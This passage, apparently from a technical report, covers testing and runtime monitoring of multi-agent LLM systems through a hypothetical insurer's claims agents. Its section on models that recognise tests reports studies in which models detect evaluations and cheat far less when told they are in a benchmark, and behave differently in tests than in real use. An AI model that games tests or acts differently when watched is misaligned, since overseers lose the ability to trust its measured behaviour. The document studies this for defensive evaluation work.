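Testers need some idea of which failures to expect. Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined records of failed runs and identified 14 failure modes, and many later studies use their list. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes three groups of these modes. Some come from the system's design, such as a missing stopping condition. Others arise between agents, for instance when one ignores another's input. The rest come from poor checking of results.

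Three annotators independently labelled 15 of the records and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two people agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.88. That is high agreement, but 15 records is a small sample for 14 modes.

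Cemri and colleagues also had a language model apply the labels. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the model matched the experts with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, which makes the 94% less impressive.

Later studies found some of the same failures in other settings. In *Ask Your Advisor*, agents could consult a stronger model. Poor checking remained common when agents repaired real software, and agents often ignored the advice when they did not choose when to ask for it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that have separate owners and private information. Three of the 14 failure modes, including lost conversation history, did not occur there because they require a shared process. Other failures occurred only because the owners were separate. The list is therefore a better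 guide to the insurer's own seven agents than to its dealings with repair firms.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that the main problem was often agents keeping a mistaken answer even after they received corrections or new evidence during a discussion. The insurer should therefore inject corrections as well as errors, for example by withdrawing a claim after the assessment agent has approved it.

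*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organising agents across 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. (This is not the Kim study of shared errors in more than 350 models.) In one, a single agent did all the work. In the other four, several agents worked independently, reported to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or both reported to an orchestrator and communicated directly with each other. Instructions, tools and computing budgets were the same throughout.

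The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. In a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, independent agents succeeded 17.0% of the time and a single agent 56.8%. Kim and colleagues define task-level error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. This gives

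- (1 − 0.631) / (1 − 0.349) ≈ 0.57 for the financial team
- (1 − 0.170) / (1 − 0.568) ≈ 1.92 for the planning team

so the financial team failed less often than one agent would have, and the planning team failed almost twice as often. An insurer should include a single agent in its tests, since the team may not be worth its extra complexity.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold and teams with an orchestrator 4.4-fold. Both figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, as estimated from the text of execution records. Task-level error rates rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The difference between the two designs suggests that central checking limits errors, but it doesn't mean that unchecked agents would make 17 times as many wrong payments. Two of the six task sets used only 20 tasks per configuration, so a single task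 changed the score by five percentage points.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked how one error spread in six agent frameworks. The experimenters put the error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents had adopted it after each message. In five frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with a designated reviewer. In chains of agents, it advanced one step at a time.

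The insurer's claims pass through three hand-offs, from intake to assessment, then to fraud check, then to payment. If each hand-off passes on an error 90% of the time, the error reaches payment in 73% of cases (0.9³). A check that cuts the rate at one hand-off to 10% lowers this to about 8%. The experiment probably overstates the danger from an ordinary mistake in a repair bill, since agents tend to give their own instructions more weight than a document they are processing.

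*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures in forecasting. In one case, agents that criticised one another's answers suppressed a correct minority view. In another, a chain of agents produced a confident probability because the later agents did not check whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Such cases show that a failure can happen, but not how often.

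Researchers have only partly replicated these findings on newer models. Kim and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and report that the same architectures tended to do best on frontier models outside their original data. The 2026 studies found several of the failures that Cemri and colleagues had described, but all predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, also found that different models fail in characteristic ways. The insurer can use the older studies to choose which faults to test, but it has to remeasure the failure rates for each new model.

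### A release test for the insurer

The insurer could test each quarterly change of model with six faults and a set of ordinary runs. Every run starts from the same saved memory and contains 100 claims. In a fault run, one claim carries the fault.

| Condition | Runs | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| A claim enters the payment queue twice while the memory is up to five seconds late | 300 | Any double payment |
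| The fraud-check agent stops responding | 300 | Any payment without clearance |
| The intake record turns a 450-dollar bill into 4,500 | 200 | More than 12 wrong payments |
| A forged invoice imitates a genuine one | 200 | More than 12 payments |
| Three false precedents support paying for a burst garden pipe | 200 | More than 12 wrong approvals |
| A customer withdraws a claim after approval | 200 | More than 12 payments |
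| No fault | 200 | More than 10 runs with a valid claim unpaid or delayed |

As with the proofs, the ordinary runs are meant to catch a system that never pays anyone. The test has 1,600 runs in total. If each takes four minutes and the insurer runs 20 isolated copies of the system at once, the test takes less than six hours.

Ordinary software enforces reservations and checks for clearance, so a single failure in either of the first two tests indicates a bug. If 1% of such faults got through, 300 runs would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one.

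The other four tests depend on how language models interpret claims, so demanding zero failures would probably block every release. Suppose the managers will accept at most 10% of injected errors getting through. With 200 independent runs and a limit of 12 failures, the binomial distribution gives these chances of passing:

| True share of errors that get through | Chance of passing one test |
|---|---|
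| 3% | 99% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 3% |

An assessor therefore knows how often this method passes a system that should fail, at least under test conditions. With only 20 runs and a limit of one failure, a system with a 10% failure rate would pass 39% of the time. The insurer should also aim for a failure rate well below its tolerance, because a system with a 5% failure rate on each of the four faults would pass all four tests only about 40% of the time.

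The insurer estimates losses by multiplying the test result by how often the fault appears in its logs. If the intake agent inflates five bills a day and 3% of these errors get through, the insurer makes about one wrong payment a week.

Real claims may be harder than test claims. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, using a larger factor when the simulation is less well validated. With a factor of three, a rate of 3% becomes 9%, which is still within the tolerance. The choice of three is a judgement. If the test finds no failures, multiplying the observed rate still gives zero, so the insurer should instead multiply the upper limit on the failure rate that the test supports, which is about 1% after 300 runs without a failure.

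The same runs can test the staff. Reid and colleagues propose giving a manager the faulty output and measuring how long the manager takes to trace the problem to its source. If a claims manager needs three days to trace a wrong payment to the intake record, a common fault could lead the insurer to make a dozen similar payments in that time.

### Five kinds of validity

Validity is how far a test measures what it claims to measure and predicts behaviour in use. Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds, and each raises a different doubt about the insurer's results.

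Content validity is the extent to which a test covers the relevant risks. None of the six faults involves repair firms raising their prices together, so a pass provides no evidence on that risk. Criterion validity is the extent to which test results agree with a trusted standard. The insurer could assess it by checking whether versions that do better in the test also make fewer wrong payments in the pilot.

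A measurement has construct validity if it captures the quality it is meant to measure. A count of messages in which agents express agreement would be a poor measure of coordination, since agents can agree on a mistake. Results have external validity if they carry over to another setting, for example if results from last year's insurance claims also hold for claims filed after a flood.

Consequential validity concerns the effects of relying on the test. If the test passes a system that overpays, the insurer loses money. If it passes one that wrongly tells customers they aren't covered, they may pay for repairs the insurer owed them. The insurer may reasonably demand more test runs to check for the second kind of error.

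### Agents that change during the test

Restoring the memory makes runs comparable but not identical. *Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) explains that weather, timing and message delays make exact repetition impossible for teams of drones and ground robots. It recommends recording each agent's starting state and the order of messages, and continuing to test the system in normal operation. The insurer needs the same records because a half-second difference determines whether two copies of the payment agent act on the same claim.

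Agents that adapt to one another may develop differently from one run to the next, even with the same starting point. *Superficial Success* studies systems that can settle on different team structures after training, so it reports three independent rounds of training and testing for each setting.

Suppose the insurer simulates the same month three times, and the assessment agent wrongly approves 2%, 3% and 11% of garden-pipe claims. The most useful finding is that the system sometimes drifts badly, which the average of about 5% hides. If the insurer had run the simulation only once, it would have had a two in three chance of missing this. It should report every result and inspect the precedents behind the worst one.

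The length of the simulation also limits what the insurer can conclude. If no run lasts longer than a month, the insurer has no test evidence about the third month of adaptation. It can run longer simulations, or restore the live memory to a tested state every month and accept that the agents lose what they have learned.

### Language models as judges

Testers can find wrong payments in the stand-in bank's records, but checking whether a letter explains a policy correctly requires reading it. People can't read every letter from 1,600 runs of 100 claims, so testers often use a separate language model as a judge.

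Judge models can be unreliable even when they receive the same information. *MAESTRO* gave three additional judge models each system's final response and the correct answer, and found that the judges disagreed about why the systems failed. Many failed runs also finished without any error signal. A judge that sees only the final response can miss a failure that was obvious while the system was running, so the insurer should also save the messages between agents.

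A judge may also share the agents' blind spots. Suppose people read 100 letters and find ten that misstate a policy, while a judge built on the same model as the agents flags only two of those ten and no correct letters. The judge agrees with the people on 92 letters but misses eight of the ten errors, and kappa is only 0.31. The insurer would report an error rate of 2% when the true rate was 10%.

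The insurer can reduce this danger by choosing a judge from another supplier, although different models often make the same errors. It should also plant letters with known mistakes and report the proportion the judge catches separately from its overall agreement with people. UK AISI did something similar with an automated monitor that looks for cheating in its tests. It checked the monitor against examples people had found to estimate how many it missed, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

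Reid and colleagues recommend calibrating a judge against human annotators and recalibrating it after any meaningful change to the agents, their tasks, their links or the judge itself. For the insurer, that means new human labels at least every quarter. The insurer doesn't need a judge for questions that ordinary software can settle, such as whether a transfer is above the limit.

### Simplified settings

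Reid and colleagues note that testers can miss failures when they simplify a test by examining agents alone, giving them fewer tools, using game-like problems, stopping after a short time or supplying unusually tidy information. For example, an intake agent that reads typed invoices perfectly may misread a photograph of a crumpled receipt.

Reid and colleagues point out that adding detail can make a simulation more realistic in general but harder to match to one particular business. The insurer could simulate thousands of lifelike customers who file claims far more or less honestly than its real ones. Replaying past claims with the customers' names removed avoids some of this guesswork. But past customers cannot respond to the new agents, so the insurer still needs simulated ones to test longer conversations.

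A pilot can check the simulation, but it may take a long time. If the intake agent inflates one bill in 1,000, a pilot with 50 claims a day will encounter the fault about once every 20 days. The insurer can plant errors in the pilot while a person holds each affected payment. If 6% of them get through in the pilot and 3% did in the simulation, this difference supports a safety factor of about two. But with fewer than a few hundred planted errors, chance alone could easily produce it.

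### Models that recognise tests

Even a test in a perfect copy of the insurer may mislead if the agents can tell that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. In 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found the ability to detect tests in other developers' models too, namely Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

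The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it then acted differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to the latter. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

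*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task. If the insurer's agents responded as Fable 5.2 did, a test that they recognised would understate their cheating almost fivefold.

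*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective and telling it an incorrect one shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong objective had the largest gaps, which suggests that misunderstanding the test contributed to the gaps. Because recognizing a test can make a model's results look either better or worse, an insurer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

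A test team can measure how obvious signs of a test affect the agents by running the same fault with and without a sentence that describes the run as a test. With 200 runs of each, a difference between 34% and 7% would be clear, but one between 6% and 3% could be chance. If the agents already suspect a test in nearly every run, the sentence tells them little new, so similar results don't prove that they would behave the same way with real claims.

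Agents can be more likely to recognise a test when they work in a group. If the intake agent writes "possible test claim" in the shared memory, all the other agents can read it. The insurer should search the memory for such notes after each run and remove them before the next. It should also keep clues out of the test claims, such as round sums, invented street names or a claim number that begins with "TEST".

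Whether agents recognise a test matters least where ordinary software enforces the rule, since a reservation blocks the second transfer whatever the agents believe. To test judgements such as whether to trust an invoice, where recognition matters most, the insurer can mix planted invoices with real ones during the pilot, using the same queue and file format. It can then compare how the agents handle the planted invoices with how they handle genuine claims that people have checked afterwards.

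## Monitoring and safe fallback while the system runs

A release test cannot cover what accumulates in the insurer's shared memory after release, and agents that recognise the test may behave differently with real claims. Runtime assurance addresses both problems by checking a system while it runs and switching to a safer action when it nears a limit. It works best for limits that ordinary software can measure, such as the distance between two robots or the total paid out in an hour. Its guarantees depend on conditions that can change unnoticed, including the number of agents.

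### The loop that adapts a system

Engineers often describe a self-adaptive system as a feedback loop called MAPE-K. The loop monitors the system, analyses the measurements, plans a change and executes it, and all four steps draw on shared knowledge (the K). *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of AI-run telecommunication networks, calls MAPE-K one of the most influential foundations for self-adaptive systems.

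Suppose the insurer uses a program to adjust the number of payment copies. The program monitors the payment queue and finds 400 claims waiting. It calculates that four copies cannot clear them by evening, so it plans a fifth copy and starts it. Its stored knowledge includes the target queue length and the number of claims a copy can handle per hour.

*Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes the managed system, here the payment copies, from the controller that changes it. Both need assurance, so the insurer has to know that five copies never pay a claim twice and that the controller doesn't interrupt a transfer when it adds or removes a copy. Another property to check is the settling time, which runs from when the controller detects the need for a change until the managed system reaches the desired state. If the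 controller detects at 10:00 that the queue is too long, and the queue is back to normal at 10:40, the settling time is 40 minutes.

Checking at runtime can also be easier than checking in advance, because many variables that were not yet fixed during development have known values. For example, an engineer might have to consider every number of copies from one to twenty before release, while the controller only has to check the change from four copies to five at runtime.

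Runtime checks may have to change along with the system. *Towards Practical Runtime Verification and Validation of Self-Adaptive Software Systems* (Tamura, Villegas and colleagues, 2013) uses the term "viability zone" for the set of states in which a system meets its requirements. In the paper's example, an online shop's contract at first covers only the number of transactions it can process. The parties later add limits on response time, with a stricter limit for premium customers. A monitor that still measured only transactions would miss breaches of the new terms, so the shop needs new monitors whenever the zone changes.

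The loop also responds only to what someone has chosen to measure. If the insurer's controller measures only the queue, it will not react when the assessment agent starts approving claims for garden pipes that the policy doesn't cover, because wrong approvals move through the queue as quickly as correct ones.

### Turning a rule into a monitor

In runtime verification, engineers derive a monitor from a formal property and run it on events as they happen. The monitor checks only the sequence of events that occurs, whereas a model checker must explore every possible sequence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, recommends runtime verification alongside proof for systems that contain a language model, which are currently impractical to verify in full beforehand.

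Take the rule that a payment may start only if the fraud-check agent has cleared the claim and the customer has not withdrawn it since. The monitor keeps one yes-or-no value for each claim and updates it after every event:

ok_now = cleared_now ∨ (ok_before ∧ ¬withdrawn_now)

The monitor stores a yes-or-no value for each claim, which takes one bit of memory however long the claim's history. A clearance sets the value to yes, a withdrawal sets it to no, and any other event leaves it unchanged. When a payment copy requests a transfer, the software allows it only if the claim's value is yes.

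A correct monitor detects every violation of the written rule among the events that reach it. It prevents violations only if it can block the action. A monitor that reads the bank's records overnight finds a wrong payment after the money has gone. No monitor can detect a violation of the rule "every approved claim is eventually paid", because an unpaid claim may still be paid later. The insurer has to replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as five working days.

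*SoK* explains that basic past-time temporal logic has no arithmetic, so it cannot naturally express a rate over a rolling window, such as a limit on hourly payouts. For these limits, engineers can use a logic that includes totals or a language designed for calculations on data streams.

Some violations consist of several events that are harmless individually, such as a change of bank details followed by a payment. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) warns that guardrails miss such chains when they check each event separately. Its framework splits a policy clause into rules about where data and actions may be, the order and timing of events, and the meaning of text. A separate monitor checks each part, and the framework combines the verdicts. Location needs special treatment because it can change indirectly, as when an employee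 moves a private folder containing a customer's medical report into a workspace shared with repair firms.

Agents may also lack a common clock. If the intake agent records a withdrawal at 10:00:01 and a payment copy on another computer starts a transfer at 10:00:01, the times do not show which came first. But if the payment copy received a message about the withdrawal before it started the transfer, the withdrawal must have come first. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) develops a logic for monitoring such workflows.

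### Switching to a simpler controller

When a monitor detects danger, the system needs a safe way to respond. The Simplex architecture pairs a complex, unverified "advanced" controller with a simple, verified "baseline" controller. A verified decision module switches between them.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) explains that the system must switch to the baseline controller while its state is still recoverable. A state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits, and recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. A warehouse robot moving at full speed half a metre from another has not collided, so its state is admissible. But if it can no longer brake in time, the state is not recoverable, and switching controllers won't help.

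The system stays within its limits whatever the advanced controller does, provided the system starts in a recoverable state, the measurements are accurate, and the baseline controller and decision module work as verified. This suits an insurer whose supplier replaces the language model every quarter. The guarantee still holds after each replacement as long as the new model cannot push the system toward a limit faster than the engineers assumed.

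*SOTER* (2018) applies this approach to robots and reports experiments in simulation and on real drones. In its surveillance example, a drone must never hit an obstacle and must never crash because its battery is low. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines Simplex with assume-guarantee contracts for systems with several components.

### Calculating when to switch

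A common way to set the switching point is to calculate how far the system could move towards its limit before the fallback takes effect. Suppose that after a storm the insurer pays advances for hotels and emergency repairs, with a limit of 50,000 dollars in any hour. Each of the four payment copies can commit up to 500 dollars a minute, and a shutdown takes three minutes to stop them all. With a limit L, n copies, a maximum rate r and a shutdown time d,

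threshold = L − n × r × d = 50,000 − 4 × 500 × 3 = 44,000 dollars

The copies can add at most 6,000 before they stop, so starting the shutdown when the hour's total reaches 44,000 keeps it from exceeding 50,000. Twenty copies could add 30,000, so the shutdown has to start at 20,000.

| Payment copies | Correct threshold | Possible total if the threshold stays at 44,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44,000 dollars | 50,000 dollars |
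| 5 | 42,500 dollars | 51,500 dollars |
| 20 | 20,000 dollars | 74,000 dollars |
| 34 | None | 95,000 dollars |

If the insurer adds 16 copies and forgets to adjust the threshold, the monitor still raises no alarm in an ordinary hour, when advances might total 8,000 dollars. The mistake shows only in an hour of heavy demand, when the limit matters most. That hour may well come on the first day with 20 copies, because the insurer adds them for the same storm that increases demand.

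The threshold therefore belongs in the operating envelope, together with the number of copies, their maximum rate and the shutdown time. It is safer to calculate the threshold from the list of active copies and lower it before a new copy can start. The shutdown time also has to include any delay in measuring the total. If the total is a minute out of date, the threshold for four copies falls to 42,000 dollars. With 34 copies, even a threshold of zero would trigger the shutdown too late, so the insurer would have to stop the copies faster or limit how much each can commit.

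The insurer also needs a rule for resuming normal payments. Mehmood and colleagues require a safety margin several times larger for switching back than for switching to the fallback, so that the system doesn't constantly alternate between the two. With four copies and a factor of three, the insurer would resume when at least 18,000 dollars of the limit was unused, that is, when the last hour's total was 32,000 or less. With 20 copies, even a factor of two would require 60,000 dollars to be unused, which is more than the whole limit, so the insurer would have to reduce the number of copies before it could resume.

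A simpler alternative for payments is to have every copy reserve money from a single ledger before it commits to a transfer. The ledger would reject any reservation that exceeds the limit. The insurer would then need no safety margin, but all advances would stop if the ledger failed. This method would not work for robots, because a moving robot cannot stop instantly.

### A safety controller for every agent

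Robots may also have no central controller to monitor the whole group. In the distributed version of Simplex, each agent has its own advanced controller, baseline controller and decision module. These use only the states of that agent and its neighbours, and each agent can switch between controllers independently.

In one case study, two robots are in a recoverable state if they can brake before they come too close:

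distance − (closing speed)² / (4 × maximum acceleration) ≥ minimum distance

The simulated robots have a maximum speed of 2.5 and a maximum acceleration of 5, and they must stay at least 2 units apart. Two robots heading straight at each other at full speed have a closing speed of 5, so they need 5² / 20 = 1.25 units to stop and must start braking while they are at least 3.25 units apart. The decision module adds a margin for the worst change that could happen before its next check, a tenth of a second later.

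Neither robot controls the other's brakes, so the method divides the responsibility equally between them. This is stricter than necessary because it rules out some safe combinations in which one robot brakes hard and the other barely slows down.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the whole group stays safe if every agent uses the scheme and the group starts in a recoverable state. They also assume that the agents are identical and can accurately sense their neighbours. If a human-driven forklift shared the warehouse, the proof would not apply even if all the robots worked perfectly, because the forklift would not use the scheme.

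The tests were simulations. Fifteen robots using only a standard flocking rule came too close to each other several times, and the flock took about 40 seconds to stabilise. With distributed Simplex, they never came too close and stabilised in about 18 seconds, and the baseline controllers were in charge for only 2.47% of the time on average. Four ground rovers on collision courses also stayed a safe distance apart, and a small electricity grid stayed within its voltage limits for two seconds. Since the flocking comparison used a single starting arrangement, most of the support for the method comes from the proof.

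The proof holds for any number of robots because a collision involves a pair of neighbours. The insurer's hourly limit is harder to divide among copies because it applies to the sum of all payments. The insurer could allow each of its four copies 12,500 dollars an hour, and each copy's software could enforce this without knowing what the others had paid. But a fifth copy with the same allowance would raise the possible total to 62,500 dollars. A busy copy might also have to stop while the others still had money left.

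### Blocking unsafe combinations of actions

Agents that learn by trial and error will try unsafe actions unless something stops them. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes a shield placed between the agents and their environment. At every step, the shield checks the joint action (the combination of all the agents' proposed actions) and replaces it if it is unsafe.

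To build a shield, engineers write the safety rule as a temporal formula and provide a rough model of the environment. A program then treats safety as a game between the environment and the shield, and finds the states from which the shield can always prevent a violation, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only joint actions that lead to such states. For example, if one robot stays in its cell and its neighbour tries to enter, the shield makes the neighbour stay too and gives it a penalty to learn from. The shield changes the actions of as few agents as possible. If two payment copies proposed to pay the same claim, a shield could let one pay and make the other wait.

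The guarantee applies even while the agents are learning. It requires that the rough model includes everything relevant to the rule, that every action passes through the shield, and that a safe action, such as staying still, is available.

In tests on four maps with two robots each, one learning method averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions without a shield and none with one. In two settings with four robots, unshielded agents collided about 207 and 14,419 times over 20,000 training episodes, while shielded agents never collided. Larger collision penalties were not an adequate substitute for a shield because some agents still collided, and on two maps they learned to avoid the penalty by no longer pursuing their targets.

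Building a single shield for all the agents becomes impractical as robots are added, because joint actions multiply with each one, just as joint states do in model checking. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two robots on their maps, so they divided the space into blocks, each with its own shield. A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise it stays where it is. This can slow the robots down. On one map, they needed an average of 13.2 steps with divided shields, 12.1 with a central shield and 11.0 with no shield. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) addresses the same scaling problem by combining shields with assume-guarantee reasoning.

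The researchers chose the blocks by hand, and a poor division can let through conflicts that the shields are meant to block. Suppose the insurer runs ten shields and assigns each claim to one by the last digit of its number. Two requests to pay the same claim go to the same shield, which can block one of them. But if one burst pipe has two claim numbers, the requests may go to different shields, and each may allow its payment.

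### Certificates with conditions

A shield needs control over every agent's actions, which nobody has when products from different companies first connect during operation. Conditional safety certificates are designed for this situation. An independent expert examines each product before release and issues a certificate that software can evaluate. The certificate guarantees a level of safety if the connected products provide certain guarantees and specified checks succeed at runtime.

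A standard example is a tractor from one manufacturer and a baler from another. The baler can control the tractor's speed and steering, so its certificate may require a guarantee that the tractor will not accelerate unexpectedly from a standstill. When a farmer connects the machines, their software evaluates the certificates, starting with the devices that depend on no others. If the machines meet the strictest conditions, the farmer may use full automation anywhere. Machines that meet only the weaker conditions can still work together, but the farmer may have to limit full automation to certain areas or do without automatic steering.

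The method requires manufacturers to agree on what each promise means and to keep their certificates accurate. On the repair exchange, a firm's agent could promise that its quotes remain binding for a day if the insurer confirms them with a signed order. If the firm had no certificate for this promise, the insurer's software could send the firm's quotes to a person. As with any contract between agents, a change on either side has to trigger a new check.

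In *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, Kabir and Papadopoulos (2020) object that contracts written in advance work only if engineers can foresee every configuration. They propose giving each system a monitoring agent that exchanges information with the other agents and assesses the current configuration. In their example, three robots have to drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. If Robot 1's drill breaks, the monitoring agents determine whether the robots can swap tasks or have to stop.

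The agents gave the expected answer in all six hypothetical scenarios the paper reports. However, each robot has only eight combinations of working tools, so the three robots together have 8³ = 512, and there are six ways to assign the tasks. An engineer could therefore list all 512 × 6 = 3,072 cases in advance. The example supports the claim that the agents can assess a known kind of configuration, but it doesn't test them on one that nobody could have foreseen.

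### Approvals that go out of date

Belter and Głąbowski find that none of these methods fully prevents a system from acting on an out-of-date approval. In a mobile network, for example, one AI controller may decide to switch off a radio carrier because traffic is low, and a safety check approves the decision. Before the network carries it out, another controller predicts a rise in traffic and needs the same carrier. Both decisions are reasonable, but the approval relied on an assumption that no longer holds.

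The same can happen at the insurer. At 10:00 a claims manager approves a payment to the account on file. At 10:05 someone changes the customer's bank details, and at 10:10 a payment copy sends the money to the new account. To prevent this, the approval should apply only to the original account and expire when the details change.

Belter and Głąbowski conclude that no existing approach does this in general for controllers from different developers that share a changing network. In open radio networks, current methods of handling conflicts mostly follow fixed rules. They may suppress an action, or reverse it after performance has deteriorated. To close the gap, Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions and dependencies behind each decision and checking them again before the decision takes effect.

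These assumptions are difficult to obtain from a language model because engineers cannot simply read its internal reasoning. The review suggests recording the conditions when the decision is made and initially checking again after any relevant change. The insurer would have to define "relevant" carefully. Its shared memory changes with every claim, so a broad definition could make approvals expire before anyone used them.

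The decision, the safety checks and the action must all fit within the control loop's time limit, and fast loops in radio networks run in 10 milliseconds to one second. If a loop has 100 milliseconds, the decision takes 60 and the action takes 25, only 15 remain for all the safety checks. The insurer has more time, because a payment can usually wait several seconds. Comparing every pair of controllers also takes much more work as their number grows. Forty controllers form 780 pairs, so the review recommends checking only the controllers that share a resource with the decision.

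When two decisions conflict, the proposed system can modify, delay or reject one of them, or reverse an action already taken. For example, it might reduce the carrier's power instead of switching the carrier off. Some actions cannot be cleanly reversed. The insurer can ask a bank to return a transfer, but the recipient may already have spent the money. Belter and Głąbowski leave open how to rank controllers whose goals are not comparable, and they have not tested their architecture, so their review is stronger evidence of the gaps than of how to fill them.

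### Harms without a formula

Monitors, like proofs, need a formula for what they check. They can check every transfer, file access and change of bank details, but they cannot directly check what a letter means, because nobody has a formula for "this letter misrepresents the customer's policy".

A monitor can apply formal rules to text if another program first translates the text into facts. *SoK* describes TemporalGuard, which turns the messages in a conversation into true-or-false statements and checks their order. The check is only as reliable as the translation. If a customer writes, "Forget it, my brother fixed the pipe," and the translator does not recognise that the customer is withdrawing the request, the monitor will apply its rule correctly and still allow the payment.

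The insurer could instead use a language model to judge each letter before it goes out. Suppose the agents write 5,000 letters a day and 1% of them misstate a policy. If the judge catches 80% of the bad letters and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones, it flags 40 bad letters and about 149 good ones. Reading the flagged letters at three minutes each takes people more than nine hours a day, and ten bad letters still reach customers. This arrangement resembles Simplex, with the judge as the decision module and people as the fallback, but it is supported only by measured error rates, not by a proof.

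Slow changes are easier to detect in totals than in individual letters. The insurer can set an alarm for a sharp rise in approved garden-pipe claims, and a formal monitor can verify that the alarm goes off within a set time. But the monitor can't verify that the approval rate was the right thing to measure.

### When the fallback is unsafe

Standing still is usually safe for a robot in an empty aisle, but stopping can cause harm elsewhere. If the insurer stops all advances after a storm, it protects its money, but a family without heating may have nowhere to sleep. The insurer should therefore define a minimum service for the fallback as well as a maximum payout. It could keep one payment copy running for urgent cases and send other cases to staff.

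The fallback's capacity also has to be checked. If 20 agent copies handle 1,200 requests an hour and the staff who take over can handle 60, the backlog grows by 1,140 an hour. The fallback must also not share the fault that caused the switch. A simple backup program that reads its payment total from the agents' delayed memory would make the same mistake they did.

Another version of Simplex removes the need to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks at runtime can replace that proof. In its case studies, the method coordinated several robots and prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. The insurer could apply this idea by regularly checking that enough staff are on duty to take over,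 and lowering the payment rate if they aren't. Predicting how quickly people will clear a queue is presumably harder than predicting the path of an aircraft, so this check would need a generous margin.

The switch can itself cause disturbances. In the electricity grid simulated by Mehmood and colleagues, each change of controller produced a sudden change in voltage, although it stayed within limits. Such disturbances are a good reason to require evidence about the people and software that provide the assurance, as well as about the system they protect, as *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* does (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019). The insurer could rehearse the switch every month, measure how long the shutdown takes and recalculate the threshold if the shutdown takes longer than three minutes.

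### When the monitor covers only one agent

If the insurer gives each of the four payment copies its own monitor, and each monitor stops its copy at 44,000 dollars an hour, the copies could together pay out 176,000 dollars an hour while every monitor works correctly. Separate monitors are enough only if engineers can divide the requirement between the agents, as they did with the distance between robots.

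Weyns and colleagues point out that in a decentralised system, no component can be expected to have accurate information about the state of the whole, and components owned by other organisations may change without notice. The best place for a monitor is therefore a point that every relevant action must pass through, which is the insurer's bank account for payments and the exchange for repair prices.

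The insurer also has to make sure that no action can bypass that point. If it gives its general claims agent a company credit card to book hotels, those bookings will not appear in the bank account until the card bill arrives. Until then, the monitor's total will be too low, even if every payment copy stays within its limit.

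## Operating records, incidents and surveys of practice

Suppose the insurer runs its agents for six days and no monitor raises an alarm. At 5,000 claims a day, that is 30,000 claims with no serious error among the payments the monitors can check. Unlike test results, this record comes from real customers, invoices and repair firms. But it supports a weaker conclusion than most managers would guess, and part of it stops applying whenever the agents change.

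### How much clean operation a claim needs

The calculation for clean test trials also works for operating records. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the insurer needs n independent claims in a row without a failure, where

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

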